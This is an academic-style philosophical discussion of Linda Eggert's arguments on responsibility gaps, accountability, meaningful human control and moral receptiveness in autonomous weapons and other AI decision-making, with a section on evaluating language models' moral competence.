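Kiener is interested in more than payment, because he thinks people can make themselves answerable for what an AI system has done simply by declaring that they are, much as they can give permission by consenting. Kiener (2025) develops this idea in a book that also defends "strict moral answerability", a kind of responsibility that does not depend on fault. A commander who made herself answerable would owe the relatives an explanation without taking the blame for a choice that was not hers. This answers Sparrow's complaint better than a waiver does. But she could explain only why she launched the weapon, and the relatives would also want to know why it bombed men who were surrendering.

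On the Fault View, whoever activates the weapon may be at fault, either for recklessness, if she knew that it might cause harm it should not cause, or for negligence, if she did not know. This leaves out the careful commander, who knowingly takes a small risk for a good enough reason. No one is to blame for the harm to her weapon's victims, who fall into Simpson and Müller's blameworthiness gap. Eggert sets aside strict liability, under which the law could make the army pay without proof of fault.

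Eggert herself objects that the Fault View and Robillard may underestimate how far a machine's agency is its own. She quotes Sparrow's remark that the actions of autonomous agents "originate in them and reflect their ends", and adds that an algorithm can follow fixed rules and still be neither predictable nor controllable. But Sparrow was describing a kind of autonomy that he thinks comes with moral responsibility. He says that if a weapon is merely unpredictable, its commander may be enough like an artillery officer to remain responsible. Eggert is writing about systems built for one task, and a system that identifies hostile vehicles does not obviously have ends of its own.

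She also argues against Robillard that autonomy is not all or nothing, since a machine may do some things independently and others under human control. He could reply by asking whether the machine or a person is responsible for each action. And he already says that a partly autonomous machine would bear responsibility in proportion to its autonomy.

### A hundred deaths or sixty

Victims can still be compensated when no one is responsible for the harm, but Eggert thinks that putting wrongs right also has value in itself. She calls this the Rectificatory Imperative. The wrongs she has in mind include harms to people whose rights someone infringed for a good reason. She thinks a world is in better moral order when the duty to make amends falls on a responsible agent than when it falls on whoever can afford to pay or happens to belong to the relevant group. If using machines means that no agent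 is responsible, that is a reason not to let them do things that may transgress people's rights.

One objection is that setting up a compensation scheme in advance resembles buying an indulgence. An army would set up the scheme so that it could harm people later, much as a sinner paid to avoid later punishment. Eggert answers that the possibility of compensation does not make a harm any more permissible. It only makes a world where such harms occur better than it would otherwise be.

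The answer is good, but it somewhat weakens her case for the Accountability Condition. If accountability is a condition for using a weapon permissibly, an army that secures accountability may be permitted to do something that was forbidden before. A preference for worlds with accountability is weaker than such a condition and gives us only one consideration to weigh against others.

Eggert calls the question of how much accountability weighs against saving lives the Reduction/Rectification Conflict. Suppose, using invented figures, that an army of human soldiers will wrongly kill 100 civilians, and that each death has a culprit who can apologise and whom a court can punish. If the army uses machines instead, they will kill 60 civilians and nobody will be accountable. Choosing the soldiers means accepting 40 more deaths so that there are people to hold to account.

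Eggert calls a preference for accountability over less harm "fetishistic" because it treats people as a means of restoring the moral balance, by having some pay compensation and others receive it. She also finds it incoherent. Whether a harm is wrongful depends on people's rights, and its wrongfulness matters because of those rights, so it makes no sense to protect them less in order to have wrongs that we can rectify. Someone who would rather have arsonists burn down ten houses than lightning burn down six, because we can punish arsonists, makes the same mistake.

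If the soldiers would also kill only 60, the machines would no longer cause fewer deaths. With the soldiers, the families could also have a trial and an apology as well as money. Eggert concludes that accountability gives us a pro tanto reason to prefer the soldiers.

This conclusion depends on the machines' victims having been wronged. Eggert compares a world where people can rectify wrongs with one where wrongful harms go unaddressed, but Agency Without Duties raised the possibility that nobody wrongs the machines' victims. If nobody does, the comparison is between 60 wrongful killings, all of them punished, and 60 terrible misfortunes, and it is far from obvious that the killings are better. Most people would not wish that a death in a landslide had been a murder, even if the police were certain to catch the murderer. Eggert's reason against using machines therefore needs an answer to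 her first puzzle, which she leaves open.

It is also unclear how much weight accountability has when the totals are nearly equal. Eggert says that it may in principle outweigh other considerations, and that its weight may vary from case to case. Yet her charge of fetishism seems to apply as much to 60 deaths against 59 as to 100 against 60. She could say that accountability never outweighs a life but can outweigh smaller harms. If both armies would kill 60 people and the soldiers would also cause a few more sprained ankles, choosing the soldiers for the sake of accountability does not seem fetishistic. In a note, however, she sets aside the complications of cases where one option harms more people but the other harms people more severely.

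Even if the state compensates the families of the 60, they cannot see a killer on trial or hear him say he is sorry, and if the system is opaque they may never learn why it attacked. But the state can still investigate and apologise for having used the machine, so the loss is real but limited. It is smaller still if courts rarely punish soldiers. If they convicted three of the 100 killers, most families in the first world would be little better off than those in the second.

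Sparrow also thinks that being unable to identify war criminals would have disastrous effects on how armies fight. If he is right, the machines' toll might rise above 60. That is a reason to doubt the figure, but it gives accountability no extra weight once the figure is correct.

### Who the sixty are

The 60 people who die may not be among the 100 who would have died otherwise. Eggert observes that self-driving cars may save people whom drunk or tired drivers would have killed, while killing bystanders who would have survived. She thinks this redistribution could be welcome in war if more accurate weapons shift risk away from the innocent.

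Simpson and Müller focus on the risk each person faces beforehand. In an example they take from the philosopher James Lenman, 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so we should expect 40 deaths. One policy halves everyone's risk, leaving 20 expected deaths. Another cuts the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million, leaving 11. The second policy saves more lives, but the million can object that it endangers them for the sake of others.

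Simpson and Müller argue that this objection does not always apply to robots. Civilians in a war zone already face a risk from human soldiers. If robots lower that risk, the civilians benefit, just as villagers in a valley that floods benefit from a dam even though it might burst. The side with the robots may benefit more, because its own soldiers no longer face any risk, but the civilians still benefit. Simpson and Müller would therefore permit robots only if they endanger civilians less than an all-human army would, and as little as the technology allows. They report that experts disagree about whether robots will generally meet the first requirement, but they think it is most feasible in the air, under water, in space and in nearly uninhabited areas.

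In the invented example, suppose 100,000 civilians live in the war zone and all are equally likely to be killed. Using machines reduces each person's risk from 10 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000, so everyone has a reason to prefer them before anyone knows who will be killed. But if the machines tend to mistake farm tools for rifles, farmers may be in more danger than before while townspeople are safer. In that case, the lower death toll would not justify the machines to the farmers.

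### Keeping a human in control

Many people hope to combine the machines' advantages with accountability by keeping autonomous weapons under "meaningful human control". In *Rethinking 'Meaningful Human Control'*, a chapter of *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, Eggert (2024) argues that such control would achieve less than they expect. When she wrote the chapter, a UN group of governmental experts had adopted eleven non-binding guiding principles on lethal autonomous weapons.

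She takes the phrase to mean direct, real-time control over life-and-death decisions. Supporters expect such control to ensure that weapons comply with the laws of war, protect human dignity and keep someone responsible. Eggert replies that those laws permit some morally wrongful killing, as she argued in *Handle With Care*. She adds that people are capable of extreme cruelty, so human control does not guarantee respect for dignity.

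Eggert builds on her earlier footnote about wrongful omissions and proposes that control matters for responsibility mainly because it makes such omissions possible. A supervisor who could and should have stopped the weapon from bombing the surrendering soldiers wrongfully allowed their deaths. The soldiers' relatives can then hold the supervisor to account, though we would still need to know when supervisors have a duty to step in.

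The supervisor must also have time to intervene, and speed is one of the main reasons for using these weapons. Suppose machines slow enough to supervise would kill 75 civilians where faster ones would kill 60. Insisting on supervision would then mean 15 more civilian deaths, and if we insisted on it only to have someone to blame, Eggert's charge of fetishism would apply again. But supervisors might catch so many mistakes that fewer than 60 civilians died, in which case accountability and reducing harm would not conflict.

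Eggert also asks whether a weapon under this kind of control is autonomous. Autonomous weapons attack without further human intervention, so requiring real-time control seems to amount to banning them. The researchers Taddeo and Blanchard disagree, because people can also exercise control at other levels, for instance by deciding which tasks to delegate. Eggert objects that we cannot show that autonomy and control are compatible by defining them so that they are.

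For accountability, though, control beforehand may often be enough. Miller points out that control comes in degrees, and that much depends on a weapon's range and payload, whether it can learn during a mission and how close civilians are. A commander who sends a short-range drone with a small payload over trenches that civilians left long ago can still be held accountable for sending it there, even if she cannot recall it.

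## Whether it is wrong to entrust such decisions to a machine that cannot care about right and wrong

Eggert thinks there could be something wrong with letting machines decide whom to kill because they cannot care whether they decide well. This could be so even if somebody were accountable for every death the machines caused, and they killed fewer innocent people than soldiers would. Of the considerations in her article, this comes closest to being an objection to the delegation itself rather than to what happens afterwards.

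### Why some decisions should be difficult

The machines lack moral receptiveness, and this lack was also Eggert's reason for rejecting machines that merely act as though they had duties. An officer who must decide whether to fire on a truck carrying both ammunition and wounded men needs all three components of moral receptiveness. She has to see the wounded men as a reason not to fire, whereas a sensor might register them only as part of the load. She has to weigh that reason against the people the ammunition will probably kill, even if she has never met such a case in training. Finally, she has to want to decide correctly and worry that she may not have.

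"Some things should be difficult," Eggert writes. One of her examples is Sophie's choice, in which a mother can save only one of her two children. If Sophie chose without distress, we would think she had failed to understand her situation, because whichever child she saves, she fails the other. Eggert thinks our frustration in such cases responds to a real loss, and she regards that frustration as a vital part of responsible agency and worth defending.

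A quick decision can still be hard to live with. A doctor at a train crash may take two seconds to choose which casualty to treat and then think about the other one for years. Eggert's point does not depend on how long the choice takes, so a machine's speed is no objection to it. But it is less clear whom the doctor's distress benefits. The wounded men in the truck gain nothing from the officer's unease if she fires anyway. Unease may make her check again or wait, but engineers could program a machine to do that too. Eggert therefore needs such concern to be valuable in itself. She says that if it has intrinsic value, correct behaviour alone is not enough, but she does not argue that it has such value. Some soldiers are also troubled by these decisions for the rest of their lives, and sparing them that would be a benefit.

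How much receptiveness matters depends on the decision. Eggert thinks people's interest in having fellow human beings decide may be enough to rule out machines in criminal sentencing. Nobody has a similar interest in who separates glass from plastic at a recycling plant. She doesn't say exactly which decisions require receptiveness, but expects it to matter most in judgements about what is just and in decisions to sacrifice someone, even when the sacrifice is permissible. By that standard, receptiveness matters little for nearly everything a self-driving car does. It becomes important in the rare crash where the car must choose between people, whereas an autonomous weapon may make that kind of decision every time it fires.

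Sentencing may be a misleading model for war, though. A defendant can address the judge and hear her reasons, and that hearing is part of what he would lose if a machine sentenced him. A soldier killed in his trench by artillery never had a hearing, even though people chose the target. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins ask whether the moral concerns about autonomous weapons are distinct from those that also apply to long-distance weapons guided by humans. On Eggert's account they should be, because an artillery officer is able to regard the men in the trench as people with rights, though he may not do so while reading out coordinates.

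### The duty to entrust moral judgement only to receptive agents

Eggert derives a duty from what a just society presupposes about its members. Her argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A just society relies on its members' being able to prefer right to wrong and justice to injustice, however much they disagree about what a good life is.
2. They therefore have a fundamental interest in one another's functioning as responsible moral agents.
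3. When we can choose whether the agents we bring into the world will be morally receptive, we have a duty to make them responsible, much as we have a duty to create just institutions.
4. We also owe it to one another to entrust moral judgements, as far as we can, only to agents capable of wanting to do the right thing.
5. Autonomous systems cannot want this, so we have a reason not to let them decide whether and whom to harm. Letting them do so may be a distinct wrong.

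Taken literally, the duty to create only responsible agents would forbid the recycling robot, if the robot counts as an agent, but Eggert does not object to recycling robots. The job we give a machine is what matters, so the argument rests on the duty about entrusting moral judgements.

We rely on one another's consciences partly because we cannot inspect our neighbours' minds or test them in a million simulated emergencies before letting them drive. If we could do this with a machine, we might not need it to have a conscience. Eggert adds that a machine may be unable to regard people as having rights. Someone whose life depends on a decision might reasonably want it made by someone who can regard him that way, however reliable a machine that cannot might be.

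The argument may not cover most uses of weapons, because weapons mostly threaten foreigners. An interest that members of a just society have in one another does not obviously protect a conscript in an enemy army. Eggert would have to say that everyone owes this duty to everyone else, which is plausible but goes beyond the premise about just societies.

If we do owe this duty to everyone, it may help answer Eggert's first puzzle, though she does not say so. The puzzle was how a machine's victim could be wronged when no machine has duties and no human has been careless. Perhaps the people who handed over the decision wronged him by doing so. But this would be a different wrong from killing him, because the people whom the weapon identifies and decides to spare would have suffered it as much as the dead. Their lives also depended on something that could not care about them. We would still need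 to explain what further wrong, if any, the dead have suffered.

### Acting for the right reasons

Eggert builds on Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, who argued in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015) that robots cannot replicate moral judgement. As she quotes them, moral judgement requires at least one of several abilities, including moral imagination, perceiving certain facts as moral considerations, having moral experiences that feel a particular way, and adjusting one's principles and one's views about cases until they fit together. In their view, robots have none of these abilities, so they cannot make moral decisions for the right reasons, and it is morally problematic to give them jobs that call for such decisions. The three philosophers applied this point beyond weapons, and *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* quotes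 them as saying that driverless cars would probably have to make life-and-death decisions too.

We can see the attraction of this view by imagining a soldier who kills only legitimate targets, but does it to win a bet. His victims have a complaint that they would not have against a soldier who was protecting his comrades, because he insults them by treating their deaths as a game. But a machine may have no reasons of its own, in which case it can no more insult its victims than a landslide can. So the case shows that bad reasons matter, but does not settle whether the mere absence of good reasons matters too.

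Eggert adds a reason why it matters that machines cannot care about right and wrong. She argues that we owe it to one another to entrust moral decisions to agents who can care about them. She also requires more of a decision-maker than Purves, Jenkins and Strawser do. If a machine acquired moral imagination, their claim that robots have none of the relevant abilities would be false, but Eggert could still object that the machine did not want to do right.

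### Judges, children and guide dogs

Eggert supports the duty with two analogies. We would not appoint psychopaths as criminal court judges, and parents have a duty to raise their children in ways that make reason, compassion and responsible agency possible. She adds that some societies limit home-schooling on democratic grounds.

The obvious reason not to appoint a psychopath as a judge is that he might be cruel or take bribes, so to test Eggert's explanation we need a case without that risk. Suppose a judge retires after twenty years, and her private diaries reveal that she never cared about justice. She passed fair sentences because she enjoyed being good at a difficult game. Many of the people she sent to prison would feel that something had been wrong, which gives Eggert some support. But few of us would overturn the sentences, and if her replacement cared deeply about justice but sentenced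 people unfairly, we would want her back. The case suggests that a judge's indifference to justice is a real reason against appointing her, but a weak one compared with the importance of fair sentences.

Raising children is a poorer comparison. Parents owe a moral education partly to the child, whose life will probably go worse without it, and Eggert does not suggest that a weapon has a life that could go better or worse. A child also grows into an adult who can do many different things, whereas the systems Eggert discusses each have one task.

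Guide dogs may be a closer comparison. Trainers teach them to disobey an order to step into traffic, so blind people trust their lives to an animal that has no idea of right and wrong, and nobody thinks this violates a duty. Eggert can reply that the dog makes no moral judgement, because it never has to choose between its owner and a cyclist. That seems correct, but it narrows her conclusion. A decision does not require receptiveness merely because someone could die. Her argument therefore does not apply to automatic emergency braking, which does the same kind of work as a guide dog.

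### A test that people can fail

Many people show little moral receptiveness, and armies do not examine recruits for it. Eggert replies that this has no bearing on machines and implies only that we should not trust every human being with grave moral decisions either. In a note she grants that people often miss the moral features of their situation and reasonably disagree about how to assess them, but what matters to her is that they grasp that something moral is at stake.

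This reply is consistent, but it makes the duty demanding. An army that gave up autonomous weapons to comply would have to ask which of its young soldiers were fit to replace them. Eggert's duty concerns a capacity, so a frightened conscript who fails to use his conscience may still meet the standard. She declines to say how to assess the capacity, and without a method we cannot tell how many soldiers would fail.

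It also follows that being human is not enough to pass the test and, on the face of it, not necessary either. A machine that could perceive moral features, reason about them and want to do right would meet the stated condition. Eggert raises this possibility in note 26 and sets it aside, along with the question of how we, with our "inferior moral minds", could judge a machine that was better at morality than we are. She says what matters for theory is whether we have grounds for thinking that only human beings, with their particular experiences and emotions, can appreciate why morality matters. In the main text she goes further and refers to agents who "by nature" cannot want to do the right thing. That claim would need an argument, and the note leaves the question open.

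### What language models can and cannot show

Eggert's premise in 2023 was that existing AI systems could not assess whether causing a harm was right or wrong, and she had only narrow systems in mind. That may still be true of software that only distinguishes tanks from tractors. But an army could now connect a weapon to a language model that can explain why most people would divert the trolley but not push the man off the footbridge, and can apply that distinction to a new case.

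A model can explain a famous example without being morally competent. In *Discerning What Matters* (2026), the philosopher Seth Lazar, Daniel Kilov and colleagues criticise existing tests of language models. According to a summary by Lazar's research group, MINT, they think the tests rely too heavily on ready-made scenarios and on predicting the right verdict, and do too little to find out whether a model recognises that it needs more information. If a scenario states that a truck carries wounded men, the model doesn't have to notice this for itself, whereas on a battlefield the only sign might be a red cross half covered in mud.

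The researchers propose assessing perception, reasoning, self-knowledge, action and reflection. Results on perception and reasoning would bear directly on two components of Eggert's receptiveness. Self-knowledge is related to the scruples she describes, since an agent that notices how little it knows can stop and ask. But a model could do well on all five without wanting to do right, just as a con man could do very well on an ethics exam. In *Beyond Verdicts*, another 2026 paper that MINT lists, Lazar and colleagues propose judging the quality of a model's moral reasoning as well as its answers, but good reasoning is also evidence of skill rather than of wanting to do right.

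We would have to look for evidence of desire in what a model does when it could gain by behaving badly and has no reason to think anyone will notice. Good behaviour in those cases would show only a dependable disposition, and philosophers disagree about whether wanting something is more than that. If wanting requires feeling, a machine without consciousness cannot pass Eggert's test, however well it behaves. Her references to scruples and frustration suggest she has feeling in mind, but she also says her point does not need a sophisticated theory of what moral agency is like from the inside.

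Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, argue that current AI systems lack moral agency but that a limited form of it may be possible without consciousness. They compare a toaster whose designers added a warning light to prevent burns with an imaginary one that turns on its light because it has deliberated and concluded that it ought to warn people. A system that could deliberate like this across many unfamiliar cases might count as a limited moral agent, though they concede that its deliberation might be only sophisticated pattern matching. Such a system could have the perceiving and reasoning that Eggert requires, but they say little about whether it would care.

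They also compare today's systems to people who grew up under strong oppression, because training imposes values that the systems cannot critically revise. This is a reason to doubt that a model's apparent concern for others is its own. But parents instil compassion too, and Eggert thinks they have a duty to, so the difference must lie in whether the child or model can later question what it learned. Researchers can study that ability without first settling whether machines are conscious.

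If a machine passed Eggert's test, her other problems would change too. It could recognise other people's rights, so it might have duties, and it might then wrong its victims itself. Formosa and colleagues think that only conscious beings can be owed anything, so such a machine might have duties to us while we had none to it. Sparrow objects that sending a punishable machine to war would not spare a life. On Formosa and colleagues' view, however, an army could send a responsible machine without risking anyone who matters morally, although nobody could make it suffer for its crimes.

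### The freedom to hold fire

Shany and Shereshevsky oppose even autonomous weapons that obey the law better than people do. They also object that a machine lacks something a decision-maker should have, but for them it is the discretion to refrain from a lawful attack. The laws of war permit soldiers to attack legitimate targets but do not oblige them to, so a soldier who finds an enemy asleep by a stream may shoot him or let him sleep. Shany and Shereshevsky consider this freedom fundamental to human dignity and to keeping war humane, and they fear that autonomous weapons would systematically use all the force the law allows.

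Designers could respond by programming the weapon with restraint, such as a rule against attacking anyone who is asleep. The weapon would then use less force than the law allows, and people would have chosen that restraint, although months earlier and for nobody in particular. Shany and Shereshevsky would presumably object that showing mercy to a type of target is not the same as deciding to spare a particular man. The designers' response does less to weaken Eggert's argument, because a weapon that spares sleeping soldiers still has no motivation to do what is right.

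The positions are reversed for a receptive machine. It would pass Eggert's stated test, but even if it felt mercy, it would not obviously satisfy Shany and Shereshevsky, who care about a human capacity to choose. They also value a soldier's freedom to hold back even out of boredom, while Eggert is interested in whether he can care about doing right.

Both accounts have difficulty with cases where a person only approves what a machine recommends. Shany and Shereshevsky also discuss systems that suggest targets to human officers, and note the criticism that people defer to them too readily. Officers who approve every target in a few seconds don't exercise their freedom to refuse or their ability to care.

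In two experiments with 5,639 participants in total, Hüholt and Szech, in *Trusting machines with morality*, found that people facing a real moral decision delegated it significantly more often when they could give it to an AI than when they could give it to another person. Earlier research had suggested that people were sceptical of AI in moral matters, so their attitude seems to change when the decision is theirs.

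*Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* describes an experiment in which people divided $10 between themselves and a stranger. They could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the stranger a payment code. About 35 per cent did, although it made the task take much longer, and they gave significantly less than the others. The researchers suggest that involving the AI made it feel easier to be selfish. It is also possible that people who already meant to keep more were more likely to involve it.

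These results support Eggert's closing warning that AI may let people shirk the weight of moral decisions by passing them to agents who cannot feel it, though sharing out $10 is very far from deciding whom to kill. She could also use them in an argument that does not depend on the intrinsic value of scruples. If people behave worse when a machine shares the decision, their behaviour will cause some of the harm, and even someone who cares only about consequences would have to count it.

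### The article's reception and Eggert's later project

Sustained replies to *Autonomised harming* are hard to find. Formosa and colleagues discuss many of the same questions, including whether a machine could be an agent with duties, but do not cite it. Eggert herself develops its ideas most clearly, in her 2024 chapter on meaningful human control. The article may have drawn few sustained replies partly because she offers it as a survey of problems, which is harder to rebut than a thesis.

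Eggert has continued this work in her project "The Ethics of Delegating to AI". According to the project profile, she examines what morally significant things might be lost if we eliminate human decision-makers. She also studies the relationship between human rights and military AI. Schmidt Sciences also mentions the question of how to justify a right against automated decision-making.

The profile also refers to a "right to a human decision", which could differ from the duty in *Autonomised harming*. A machine that cared about justice would satisfy a defendant's right to a judge who can care about justice, but not a right to a human judge.
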